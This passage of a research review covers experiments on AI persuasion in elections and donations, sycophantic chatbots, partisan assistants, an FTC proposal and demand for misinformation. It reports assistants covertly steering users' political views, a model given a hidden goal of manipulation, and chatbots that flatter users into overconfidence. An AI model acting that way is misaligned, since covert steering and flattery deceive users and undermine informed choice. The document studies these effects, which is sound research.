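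In the final experiment, which used real money, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to win donations to the charity. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence, more than three times as much.

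Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers set. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the subject. They built a general assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular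 government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other users had an ordinary assistant, and after eight weeks some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers asked everyone whether they supported a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved 1% of votes in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved 21%. The 1% shift is too small to distinguish from zero, but a more sensitive measure that combined three questions detected a slight effect. On that measure, the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large.

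The open conversation also shows that the size of a shift in opinion corresponds only loosely to the number of votes it changes. The conversation moved people by about half a step on a five-step scale but changed a fifth of the hypothetical votes, presumably because many people were already close to switching.

Covert persuasion failed mainly because the assistant rarely raised the subject. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it targeted never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers chose a subject that touches on jobs and money, paid users for at least ten conversations a week, and later added economic news to the app to create more openings. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations, so a company pushing a view on abortion would have had far fewer openings.

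When the subject did arise, the assistant argued only briefly. It wrote about 54 words on basic income in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than those who had fewer.

The tenfold difference is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but measured the effect of many covert ones weeks after they took place. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, its estimated effect on those who received it was about two-fifths as large as the open conversation's. This comparison is less reliable because users determined when openings arose.

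Users of the covertly persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That gives companies a commercial reason to avoid covert persuasion, but only while users can switch to another assistant.

The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, but a company could also train the model to be more persuasive or choose which sources it reads. The covert assistant also argued against each user's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A company trying to win a referendum would push everyone in the same direction. If 1% of voters switched from no to yes, the gap between the two sides would shrink by 2 points, which could decide a very close vote if nearly everybody used the same assistant.

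### Whether persuasion makes decisions worse

A person who changes their mind may be correcting a mistake or making a new one. In the experiments on candidates, researchers randomly assigned the AI a side, and nobody knows which candidate each participant would have chosen with full information. The AI could therefore have moved opinions by ten points while helping as many people as it misled.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used a clearer standard in the bias-warning experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that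 favoured the opposing party. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leading politicians.

Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. Warned participants wrote longer messages and argued back more rather than ignoring the AI. The warning worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

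Arguing back is usually a good defence against persuasion, but here people used it to resist arguments that were probably right. The economists may be mistaken about some of these questions, but a voter who resists their views because of a photograph has not identified an error. A general warning of bias gives people a reason to trust the AI less but doesn't identify which of its claims to doubt.

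More specific information may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment on British policy issues, showing people the chatbot's instructions to persuade them made it less persuasive, while a simple label did little. People who read the instructions at least know which position the AI is arguing for. Lin and colleagues instead told their participants beforehand that the AI was neutral. Nature Asia (2025) reports that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but according to the study's supplementary material, they learned this only afterwards.

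Without help, people are bad at telling which claims to doubt. In the experiments with debaters, listeners were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive, so a campaign that sticks to accurate claims may have little advantage in these conversations. The AI was more persuasive than humans even among listeners who already knew more about an issue, though by a somewhat smaller margin.

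David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* studies, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". For example, an AI campaigning against Measure A in Oakland could truthfully mention the colleges' probation, their four chancellors and the flooring company's donation, but leave out that the tax costs only $48 a year and pays for courses.

To find out whether persuasion improves votes, researchers would need to measure more than whether people change their minds. They could test whether people know more true facts afterwards, including facts that favour the other side, or whether their votes match their policy views more closely. The corrective conversations in the earlier trials show that AI can move people towards the truth, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.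 Because the technique works in either direction, the result depends on who instructs the AI.

### Rival campaigns

In an election, both sides can use persuasive AI. If they are equally persuasive to the same voters, average opinion may not change. Voters might even benefit from hearing both sides, as a jury does. But these experiments mostly gave people one side of an issue, so they cannot show whether two persuasive AIs leave voters better informed or just more confused.

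The AIs arguing for American candidates also made their candidate's existing supporters say they were more likely to vote, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They had no clear effect on whether the other candidate's supporters intended to vote. If both campaigns used such AIs, turnout could rise on both sides even if nobody switched candidates.

Access to the most persuasive models may also be unequal. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Velez and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to models from four companies and found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. A campaign that can afford the most persuasive model might therefore have an advantage.

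Reaching more voters would probably matter more than using a more persuasive model. If two campaigns each change 10 votes per 100 conversations, and one talks to 4% of the electorate while the other talks to 2%, the first gains 0.4% of the vote and the second 0.2%. Switching to a model that changed 12 votes per 100 conversations would gain the second campaign only another 0.04%, while talking to twice as many people would close the gap. Money buys both reach and better models, so this doesn't remove the inequality, but it suggests that the advantage would go to whoever controls the places where people already talk to AI.

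Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign has the same access to AI, an AI company can tilt the contest by deciding which positions its models will generate arguments for. But cheap AI could also help a small charity or local group compete with richer opponents. And an AI that is right 80% of the time might be better than a misleading attack advertisement, though not better than the official voter guide.

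### Persuading donors, shoppers and voters

The donation experiment gives no sign that AI has more trouble changing what people do with their own money than changing their political opinions. It should have more trouble if personal stakes protect people from persuasion. Unlike a vote, a listener's decision to give away part of the bonus was certain to take effect, and the AI still raised the average gift by 21% of the money available. Salvi and colleagues found that a persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book in a shopping experiment.

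However, £1 is not much to lose, and donating it was not necessarily a mistake. The AI was instructed to explain what gifts achieve, which a generous person may have been glad to learn. A donation also resembles a vote in that the benefits go to other people and the donor rarely sees them. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people even when their own money is at stake, but it does not show that AI could just as easily talk them into wasting their savings.

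Studies that measure only opinions also can't show how AI affects what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across their experiments, an AI's effect on what people thought did not predict its effect on what they did. An argument might raise money for a charity while barely changing opinions about it, or change opinions without raising money.

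The fairest test would use the same method on private and political choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came close, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Some discussed public policy, personal finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them. A control group read cards that were also one-sided, so the experiments measured the effect of conversation beyond that of reading slanted material. Afterwards, participants could act on their new opinions, including by committing money.

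The AI's influence differed between the three subjects and between countries. These differences can't be attributed to stakes alone, because the arguments and decisions also differed. A better experiment would keep the arguments the same and vary only who bears the consequences of a mistake. For example, participants could talk to the same AI and then either choose an insurance plan for themselves or vote on one for a large group.

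The election experiments suggest that how easily AI persuades people depends less on the stakes than on how settled their opinions are. A single vote made almost no difference to the person casting it in either the presidential race or the psychedelics measure, but the AI swayed people far more on the measure. Someone buying a first washing machine may likewise be easier to sway than a committed partisan, even though the buyer has more to lose.

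Private decisions may even be more exposed to AI persuasion in one respect. A shopper who asks a shop's chatbot about washing machines has already started the conversation the seller wants, whereas the covert political persuader had to wait for an opening and usually didn't get one.

The effects of political persuasion seem to fade over weeks or months, but a campaign needs them to last only until election day. A voter who later changes their mind again cannot take back the vote, whereas a shopper who regrets a purchase can sometimes return it.

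## Whether people prefer accurate or agreeable assistants

An assistant can mislead people simply by agreeing with them, even if it isn't serving a seller or a campaign. If stakes and feedback determine what people want from an assistant, users would drop an agreeable one only when its errors cost them money.

Suppose a flattering assistant is wrong 10 percentage points more often than a blunt one, and each flattering answer gives the user $2 worth of pleasure. If choosing the wrong washing machine costs a shopper $100, the extra errors cost $10 on average, so the shopper is better off with the blunt assistant. If an election result is worth $1,000 to a voter who has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it, the extra errors cost a thousandth of a cent on average, so the voter is better off with the flattering one.

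Researchers do not seem to have tested this prediction directly. In the experiments that come closest, people often preferred agreeable assistants even for private matters, but they did not want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give.

### How assistants learn to agree

Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it. As Timoneda explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), developers first train a model on large collections of text, then on examples of questions with good answers. The model then writes several answers to each of thousands of questions, and people rank them. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the resulting assistant learns to agree with its users.

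Training can exaggerate a weak preference. If people choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time, a model trained to predict their choices learns to score agreeable answers slightly higher. An assistant trained hard enough to maximize those scores may then agree nearly every time.

The people who rank the answers also lose little if they prefer a wrong one. They judge advice about, for example, washing machines they will never buy, so, like voters, they have less incentive than a shopper to pick the accurate answer.

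Users sometimes object when an assistant becomes too agreeable. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and users soon complained that it echoed their assumptions and moods, as Andy Hall recounts in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, a Free Systems post. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would rely less on short-term feedback.

### Certainty, extremity and admitting fault

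Agreeable assistants can make people more convinced they are right. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 participants. In the first, people imagined themselves in a written scenario and read an AI's response. In the second, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got agreeable responses felt more in the right, by about 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, and were less willing to repair the relationship. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* adds that participants rated the agreeable responses as better and more trustworthy. The researchers partly blame the AI's failure to mention the other person's point of view.

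A quarrel with a friend is a private matter with real stakes, so the theory predicts that people will want honest advice about it. But they get poor feedback on whether the advice was good, because a friend who stops calling may never explain why.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, but validation made the conversations enjoyable. A company could therefore keep much of the pleasant tone while presenting the facts more evenly.

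The chatbots in that research were instructed to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes on the four polarised political issues the research covered.

Ordinary chatbots can still mislead people about neutral facts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind some numbers. If the rule is "even numbers" but someone believes it is "even numbers that rise by two", an assistant that offers 8, 10, 12 as another example reinforces the mistake without saying anything false. An unmodified chatbot raised people's confidence and hindered discovery about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. People who saw random examples that fitted the true rule discovered it five times as often.

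These comparisons were between different kinds of AI responses, so they don't reveal whether an agreeable assistant is worse than no assistant.

### Decisions made with a flattering adviser

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did include decisions made without a chatbot. Each participant did ten of 30 tasks, which included dividing savings between a safe account and shares, estimating a tax bill, giving money to a stranger, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one.

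| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between people with opposite leanings, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More flattering chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap, while the more flattering one made no clear difference. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

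In the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which matters because people can converge on a wrong answer. Answers converged about as much in the moral tasks as in the others. This is some evidence against a sharp divide between private and collective decisions, although Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved.

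They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and on average the models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot. Sycophancy had not clearly risen or fallen since 2024.

### What people say they want and what they choose

In an international survey of what people want from AI, respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain (2026) cite that survey in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* and test whether people's ratings reflect this preference. They assigned about 400 people to use one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini to discuss policy issues or get feedback on an email. One version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, two had instructions to be agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions.

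In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified version and 9% for the most agreeable one. But participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the unmodified one. They did not rate the agreeable versions above the unmodified one.

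The quality of the finished emails did not clearly differ between versions, so participants who got flattering feedback had little sign that it was hurting them. Their situation was closer to voting than to buying a leaky washing machine.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them. The agreeable chatbot was the one 54.6% preferred to continue with. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. This suggests that at least some people chose comfort for its own sake.

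In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, those assigned the agreeable chatbot continued to find it more helpful than those assigned the neutral one found theirs, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral group). The trial may have been too short for participants to learn that career or relationship advice was bad, and they could not switch chatbots.

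Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot again. About 65% did, but the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering version, which people also found slightly less useful and enjoyable. This fits the other results because the ordinary chatbot already agreed with people a good deal. People seem to dislike bluntness but gain little from extra flattery. The figures combine tasks that paid participants for good decisions with tasks that did not, so they cannot show whether money made people less tolerant of flattery.

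Participants were more interested in AI help with tasks that had a correct answer than with moral ones. That fits a milder version of the theory, in which people seek advice where they expect it to be useful and rely on their own views elsewhere.

### Choosing an assistant by its politics

Partisans mostly choose an assistant with their own political leaning. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo let 293 American adults choose one of two chatbots to check eight political headlines, half of them false. One chatbot drew on outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75% of moderates, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Participants earned a flat fee, with no bonus for accuracy.

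The right-leaning chatbot was somewhat less accurate, correctly identifying 80% to 86% of true headlines across this experiment and an earlier one, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. The difference was modest partly because both had to consult fact-checking organisations where possible. People generally moved towards whatever verdict they got. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, their trust in it fell by about one point on a five-point scale.

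Someone who chooses a like-minded chatbot may still prefer accuracy to comfort. A conservative who thinks Fox News is more reliable than The Guardian should choose a right-leaning chatbot even when $1,000 depends on getting the answers right. Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which people judge a source by how often it agrees with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, they come to trust like-minded sources too much. Larger rewards for accuracy would not correct this mistake, but feedback might.

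Much less is known about how people use openly partisan chatbots in everyday life. He and colleagues cite preliminary research in which Republican users of X tended to check claims with Grok, which its maker xAI has promoted as "not woke", rather than with the more neutral Perplexity. However, The New Republic describes a 2025 survey in which Americans perceived xAI's models as the second most left-leaning of eight companies' models.

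### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied what people personally stand to lose while letting them choose between accurate and agreeable assistants. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) comes close, because it varied the stakes and let participants decide whether to request AI advice. They requested it much less often when money was at stake. When they had advice, financial stakes made them more accurate because they were more willing to override it. High stakes may therefore lead some people to rely less on AI instead of looking for a more honest assistant.

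A direct test would let participants try an accurate assistant and an agreeable one, then choose between them before each question. In some rounds, a correct answer would earn the participant $2. In others, the participant would cast one of 101 votes, and everyone would get $2 if the majority was right. If the other 100 people voted at random, the participant's vote would decide the result about 8% of the time, so being right would be worth only about 16 cents on average.

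After each round, the researchers would tell half the participants whether they had been right. They would mix questions about running costs with questions about crime or immigration. If the theory is correct, people should choose the accurate assistant most often when they answer for themselves and get feedback. The researchers would also need to ask participants which assistant they think is more accurate, to distinguish people who want flattery from people who mistake it for accuracy.

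### Political answers that depend on the user

Users can get slanted answers without choosing a slanted assistant. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT a user's partisan opinions through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it about other subjects. Its answers varied with the politics it had inferred. When ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers most resembled those it gave left-leaning users.

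Timoneda tested six AI systems in 7,500 conversations. Simulated users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took each user's side, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude gave its opinion to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else, but did not adopt their views. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

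Developers test for political even-handedness, but some of their tests can miss an assistant's tendency to agree with its user. Timoneda explains that OpenAI grades answers to about 500 prompts, each written with five slants, and that Anthropic asks for opposing positions in paired prompts. Both vary the wording of a single question instead of the user's identity over a conversation. An assistant could pass if it treats both sides' questions fairly, even if it still agrees with whoever it is talking to.

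Hall wants assistants to slant their answers only when users explicitly choose a slant. In his prototype, the assistant first gives a neutral answer, then offers a menu of perspectives, such as a libertarian one. Users would know which perspective they were getting and could compare it with others. Hall cites his research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, which found that Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. He discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto.

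The choices in He and colleagues' experiment suggest that many people would pick their own side from such a menu. Hall acknowledges that this could create echo chambers and that users might rarely open the menu. But the fact-checking results suggest that openly slanted answers can be nearly as accurate if every version has to consult reliable sources. When an assistant tailors its answers without telling users, they have no such choice and no reason to look for the arguments they are missing.

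### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some undisclosed steering by AI assistants as deception. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that companies might violate the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices if their chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives". The commission reasons that companies advertise their assistants as accurate, so customers do not expect them to serve other aims. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the warning also covers companies that alter answers to comply with state AI laws such as Colorado's.

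Critics object to letting the government decide which answers are ideological. Keith Fentonmiller argues in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived customer and ignores Supreme Court rulings on free speech. The New Republic notes that the proposal cites Grok only as an example of how companies advertise accuracy, although xAI has repeatedly adjusted Grok in line with Elon Musk's views. Public comments were due by July 31, and the digital rights group EFF urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal (Noble and Tsukayama, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, 2026). The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

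The commission's reasoning could also apply to an assistant that quietly adopts each user's politics, since the user expects accuracy and gets agreement. But a rule against deliberate steering might not cover sycophancy that is a by-product of training. Disclosure would help with either problem only if users acted on it. The New Republic reports that the commission cites a figure from Anthropic's research on its own users: people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.

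### One assistant for work and politics

People usually ask political questions of the same assistant they use for everything else, so demand for accuracy at work may keep its political answers accurate too. In the washing machine example, someone choosing one assistant for both questions would weigh $10 in extra shopping errors against $4 worth of flattery. They should pick the blunt assistant, which would also give them accurate political answers.

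That protection fails if a company can make one assistant blunt about washing machines and flattering about politics. The user would then get $2 worth of political flattery for a thousandth of a cent. Carl Shulman imagined an assistant that reasons differently about politics and code, and Timoneda's results suggest that companies can already separate topics, at least for opinions. All six systems sided with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they differed widely on abortion. Companies can also change these policies between versions. Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

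Using the same assistant for work might even make its political answers less candid. Rathje and colleagues found that people see a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased, so a company may worry that a user who dislikes an answer about immigration will stop trusting the assistant with spreadsheets. Refusing to take sides reduces that risk but leaves the voter without advice.

The argument is more convincing for questions of fact. On climate change, five of the six systems gave every user the same position, while Grok accommodated sceptics. An assistant that can search for and read documents accurately for a lawyer can use the same skills to check whether Measure A needs two-thirds of the vote. Commercial pressure for accuracy at work should therefore help voters more with what a measure does than with whether they are right to support it.

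## Misinformation research and the demand for false beliefs

Researchers who study misinformation disagree about why false political beliefs are so common. If the reason is that falsehoods are easy to find, AI should make the problem much worse, because it can produce them for almost nothing. If the reason is that voters want comfortable falsehoods, neither more falsehoods nor accurate assistants should change their beliefs much.

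### Cowen's forecast

Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told CNBC in June 2023 that they were "going to be a mess" because of false AI content, according to The New Republic. But that autumn, in a column published in The Star as *People want to believe* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that AI-generated misinformation would not be a major problem in the American campaign.

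Cowen argued that people already meet more lies in a day than they can evaluate, so more lies make little difference. Attention and the wish to believe are scarce. After the 2020 election, many of Donald Trump's supporters wanted to think he had been wronged, and they didn't need a fake video of officials forging ballots to believe him when he said he had been. Barack Obama's release of his birth certificate likewise failed to persuade people who wanted to believe he was born abroad.

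Ilya Somin agrees in *The Demand for Political Misinformation is a Bigger Problem than the Supply*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, and traces the demand to voters' weak incentives to seek the truth. Cowen emphasizes resentment and distrust more, and thinks governments could reduce the demand by solving serious problems. He points out that Americans trusted their government more for a couple of decades after the Second World War. A single vote mattered about as little then as it does now, so weak incentives alone cannot explain why the demand for false beliefs changes. They may explain why voters can hold such beliefs with little harm to themselves, while distrust helps determine which ones they want.

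### What happened in 2024

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examines all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak at events.

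Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. In the best-known American case, a phone message used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The message was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it almost as easily.

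Most fakes didn't involve AI. Campaigners and pranksters used "cheap fakes", made with actors or ordinary editing, such as a clip of Kamala Harris slowed down to make her sound drunk. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found these seven times as often as AI-generated content in the US campaign. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common.

Cowen's forecast therefore fits what researchers found, but the evidence for his explanation is weaker. A list of known fakes omits the ones nobody spotted, and it doesn't measure how many votes the others changed. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar prediction before the elections, for a different reason. They argued that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but no easier to distribute. This limit on supply would protect voters even if they didn't want to believe falsehoods.

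The demand argument is also weaker where misinformation was scarce before AI. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may apply best to close, polarised races in which voters already have all the misinformation they want. Suppose a partisan reads five political stories a day and can already find 500 false ones that they like. If AI adds another 5,000, the partisan still reads five. But before AI, hardly anyone would have bothered to invent a scandal about Oakland's $48 college tax. With AI, it would take a few minutes, and most voters would have no settled opinion to protect them from it.

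Four of the 78 cases were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan set these aside because a more convincing video could help a scam succeed. Political fakes can be crude because their audience often already agrees with the message, whereas someone with savings to lose has a reason to look closely. In this respect, better fakes may threaten private decisions more than collective ones.

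### Who sees false news

In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (2020), Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler measured exposure to false news with software that volunteers installed to log the web pages they visited. About 44% of American adults visited at least one untrustworthy site in the final weeks of the campaign, but these sites supplied only about 6% of the news articles people read. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made about 62% of the visits to these sites. Browsing records miss what people see inside apps or hear from friends, and a visit doesn't show that the visitor believed the page.

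Data from the platforms cover more people. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), by Nir Grinberg and colleagues, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 1% of these users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. But such data usually cover only one platform, and they show what could have appeared on someone's screen, not what the person read. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* concludes from this kind of research that misinformation often does not reach most of the online public.

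This concentration fits the demand argument, since people who want false news can find a great deal of it while others see little. It could also arise if platforms' algorithms kept showing similar content to anyone who clicked once. Both studies counted only particular websites, so they would have missed a false claim that a president made on television, which is how many Americans first heard that the 2020 election had been stolen. A false belief can therefore become common even if few people visit untrustworthy sites.

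Surveys measure beliefs directly, whatever their source, but some respondents give answers that favour their side instead of the answers they believe. The results also depend on which claims the researchers ask about. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a combined analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. It also cites experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons made people doubt accurate reports as well as false ones.

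Large numbers of AI fakes could therefore do harm even if hardly anyone believed them, by giving people an excuse to reject real evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the "liar's dividend", the advantage that powerful people gain when they can dismiss a genuine but embarrassing recording as AI-generated. The demand argument doesn't reduce this risk, because someone who wants to keep a false belief will welcome a reason to ignore a video that disproves it.

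### Accurate news or friendly news

People may choose a like-minded news source or chatbot for comfort or because they think it is more accurate, so their choices alone don't show whether they want false beliefs. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) separated the two motives in experiments with about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Biden or Trump in 2020.

The experiments used the Boston Herald, a newspaper that few participants knew well. In the first experiment, everyone learned that Congress's nonpartisan budget office had studied a Democratic plan for a $15 minimum wage. The office estimated that the plan would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The Herald had published one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the lost jobs. Half the participants learned about the balanced article, and half about the one that suited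 Republicans. Everyone could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of Herald articles.

The second experiment used a Republican healthcare plan, which the budget office expected to cut the deficit but leave over 20 million more people uninsured. This time the one-sided article, which mentioned only the uninsured, suited Democrats.

| Participants | Sign-ups after balanced reporting | Change if the reporting favoured Republicans | Change if the reporting favoured Democrats |
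|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | About 18% | −8.6 points | −2.6 points (could be chance) |
| Trump voters | About 19% | +0.5 points (could be chance) | −5.2 points |

Chopra and colleagues estimate that readers' desire for accuracy and their desire to have their beliefs confirmed mattered about equally. If readers cared only about accuracy, a slant in either direction should have made them less likely to sign up. Biden voters thought the newsletter less accurate when its reporting favoured Democrats, but few turned it down for that reason. If readers cared only about having their beliefs confirmed, a slant towards their own side should have made them more likely to sign up, but it produced no significant rise in either group.

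This demand is milder than the kind Cowen and Somin describe. The participants tolerated a friendly slant but didn't seek it out. They also cared considerably about accuracy, although knowing the truth about a minimum wage bill would hardly ever benefit them personally. Caplan's theory of rational irrationality would predict less concern for accuracy than this. Chopra and colleagues suggest that people may value accurate news for its own sake.

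However, the Herald had left out a fact, and readers may forgive an omission more easily than a lie. The participants also had to judge a newspaper they hardly knew, and most declined its newsletter whatever they had learned about the paper. The experiment doesn't measure demand for false news among the small minority who read most of it, and their demand may be much stronger.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that making news more accurate does little to attract partisans. In *Do people demand fact-checked news?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2022), American Democrats could sign up for a newsletter drawn from a source on their own side. Adding fact-checks made them see the newsletter as more accurate but barely changed overall demand, and reduced it among Democrats with strong ideological views. A company that advertised a fact-checked political assistant might get the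 same response.

Neither experiment compared political news with information for private use. Researchers could offer the same people a slanted newsletter about a party they support and a slanted review of a car they hope to buy. If stakes matter, people should be quicker to reject the slanted review.

### What cheap production could change

The supply of synthetic content has grown enormously since 2024. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics, describes it as prevalent across most social media and says much of it is designed to grab attention or rank high in searches. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the volume and reach of manipulated content were far greater than in earlier conflicts, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). War may be a special case, because people badly want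 news from places they can't see, and for the first few hours there may be little genuine footage to compete with the fakes.

AI might also lower the barrier to distribution that Kapoor and Narayanan emphasised. Someone who controls thousands of fake accounts can have them repost one another until a fringe claim looks popular. Russia did this with human staff in 2016, and a study that Brookings describes found no link between exposure to its Twitter campaign and changes in people's views. But those accounts mostly broadcast messages, whereas accounts run by AI could hold a separate conversation with every user who replied. Conversations moved opinion by ten points or more in the persuasion experiments, though the accounts would still need users to reply.

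If persuasion becomes cheap, politicians may use it for more than winning the next vote. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models an elite, such as a governing party, that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift opinion. Moving opinion twice as far costs more than twice as much. Because the elite doesn't know which policy it will want next year, it has a reason to keep the public divided.

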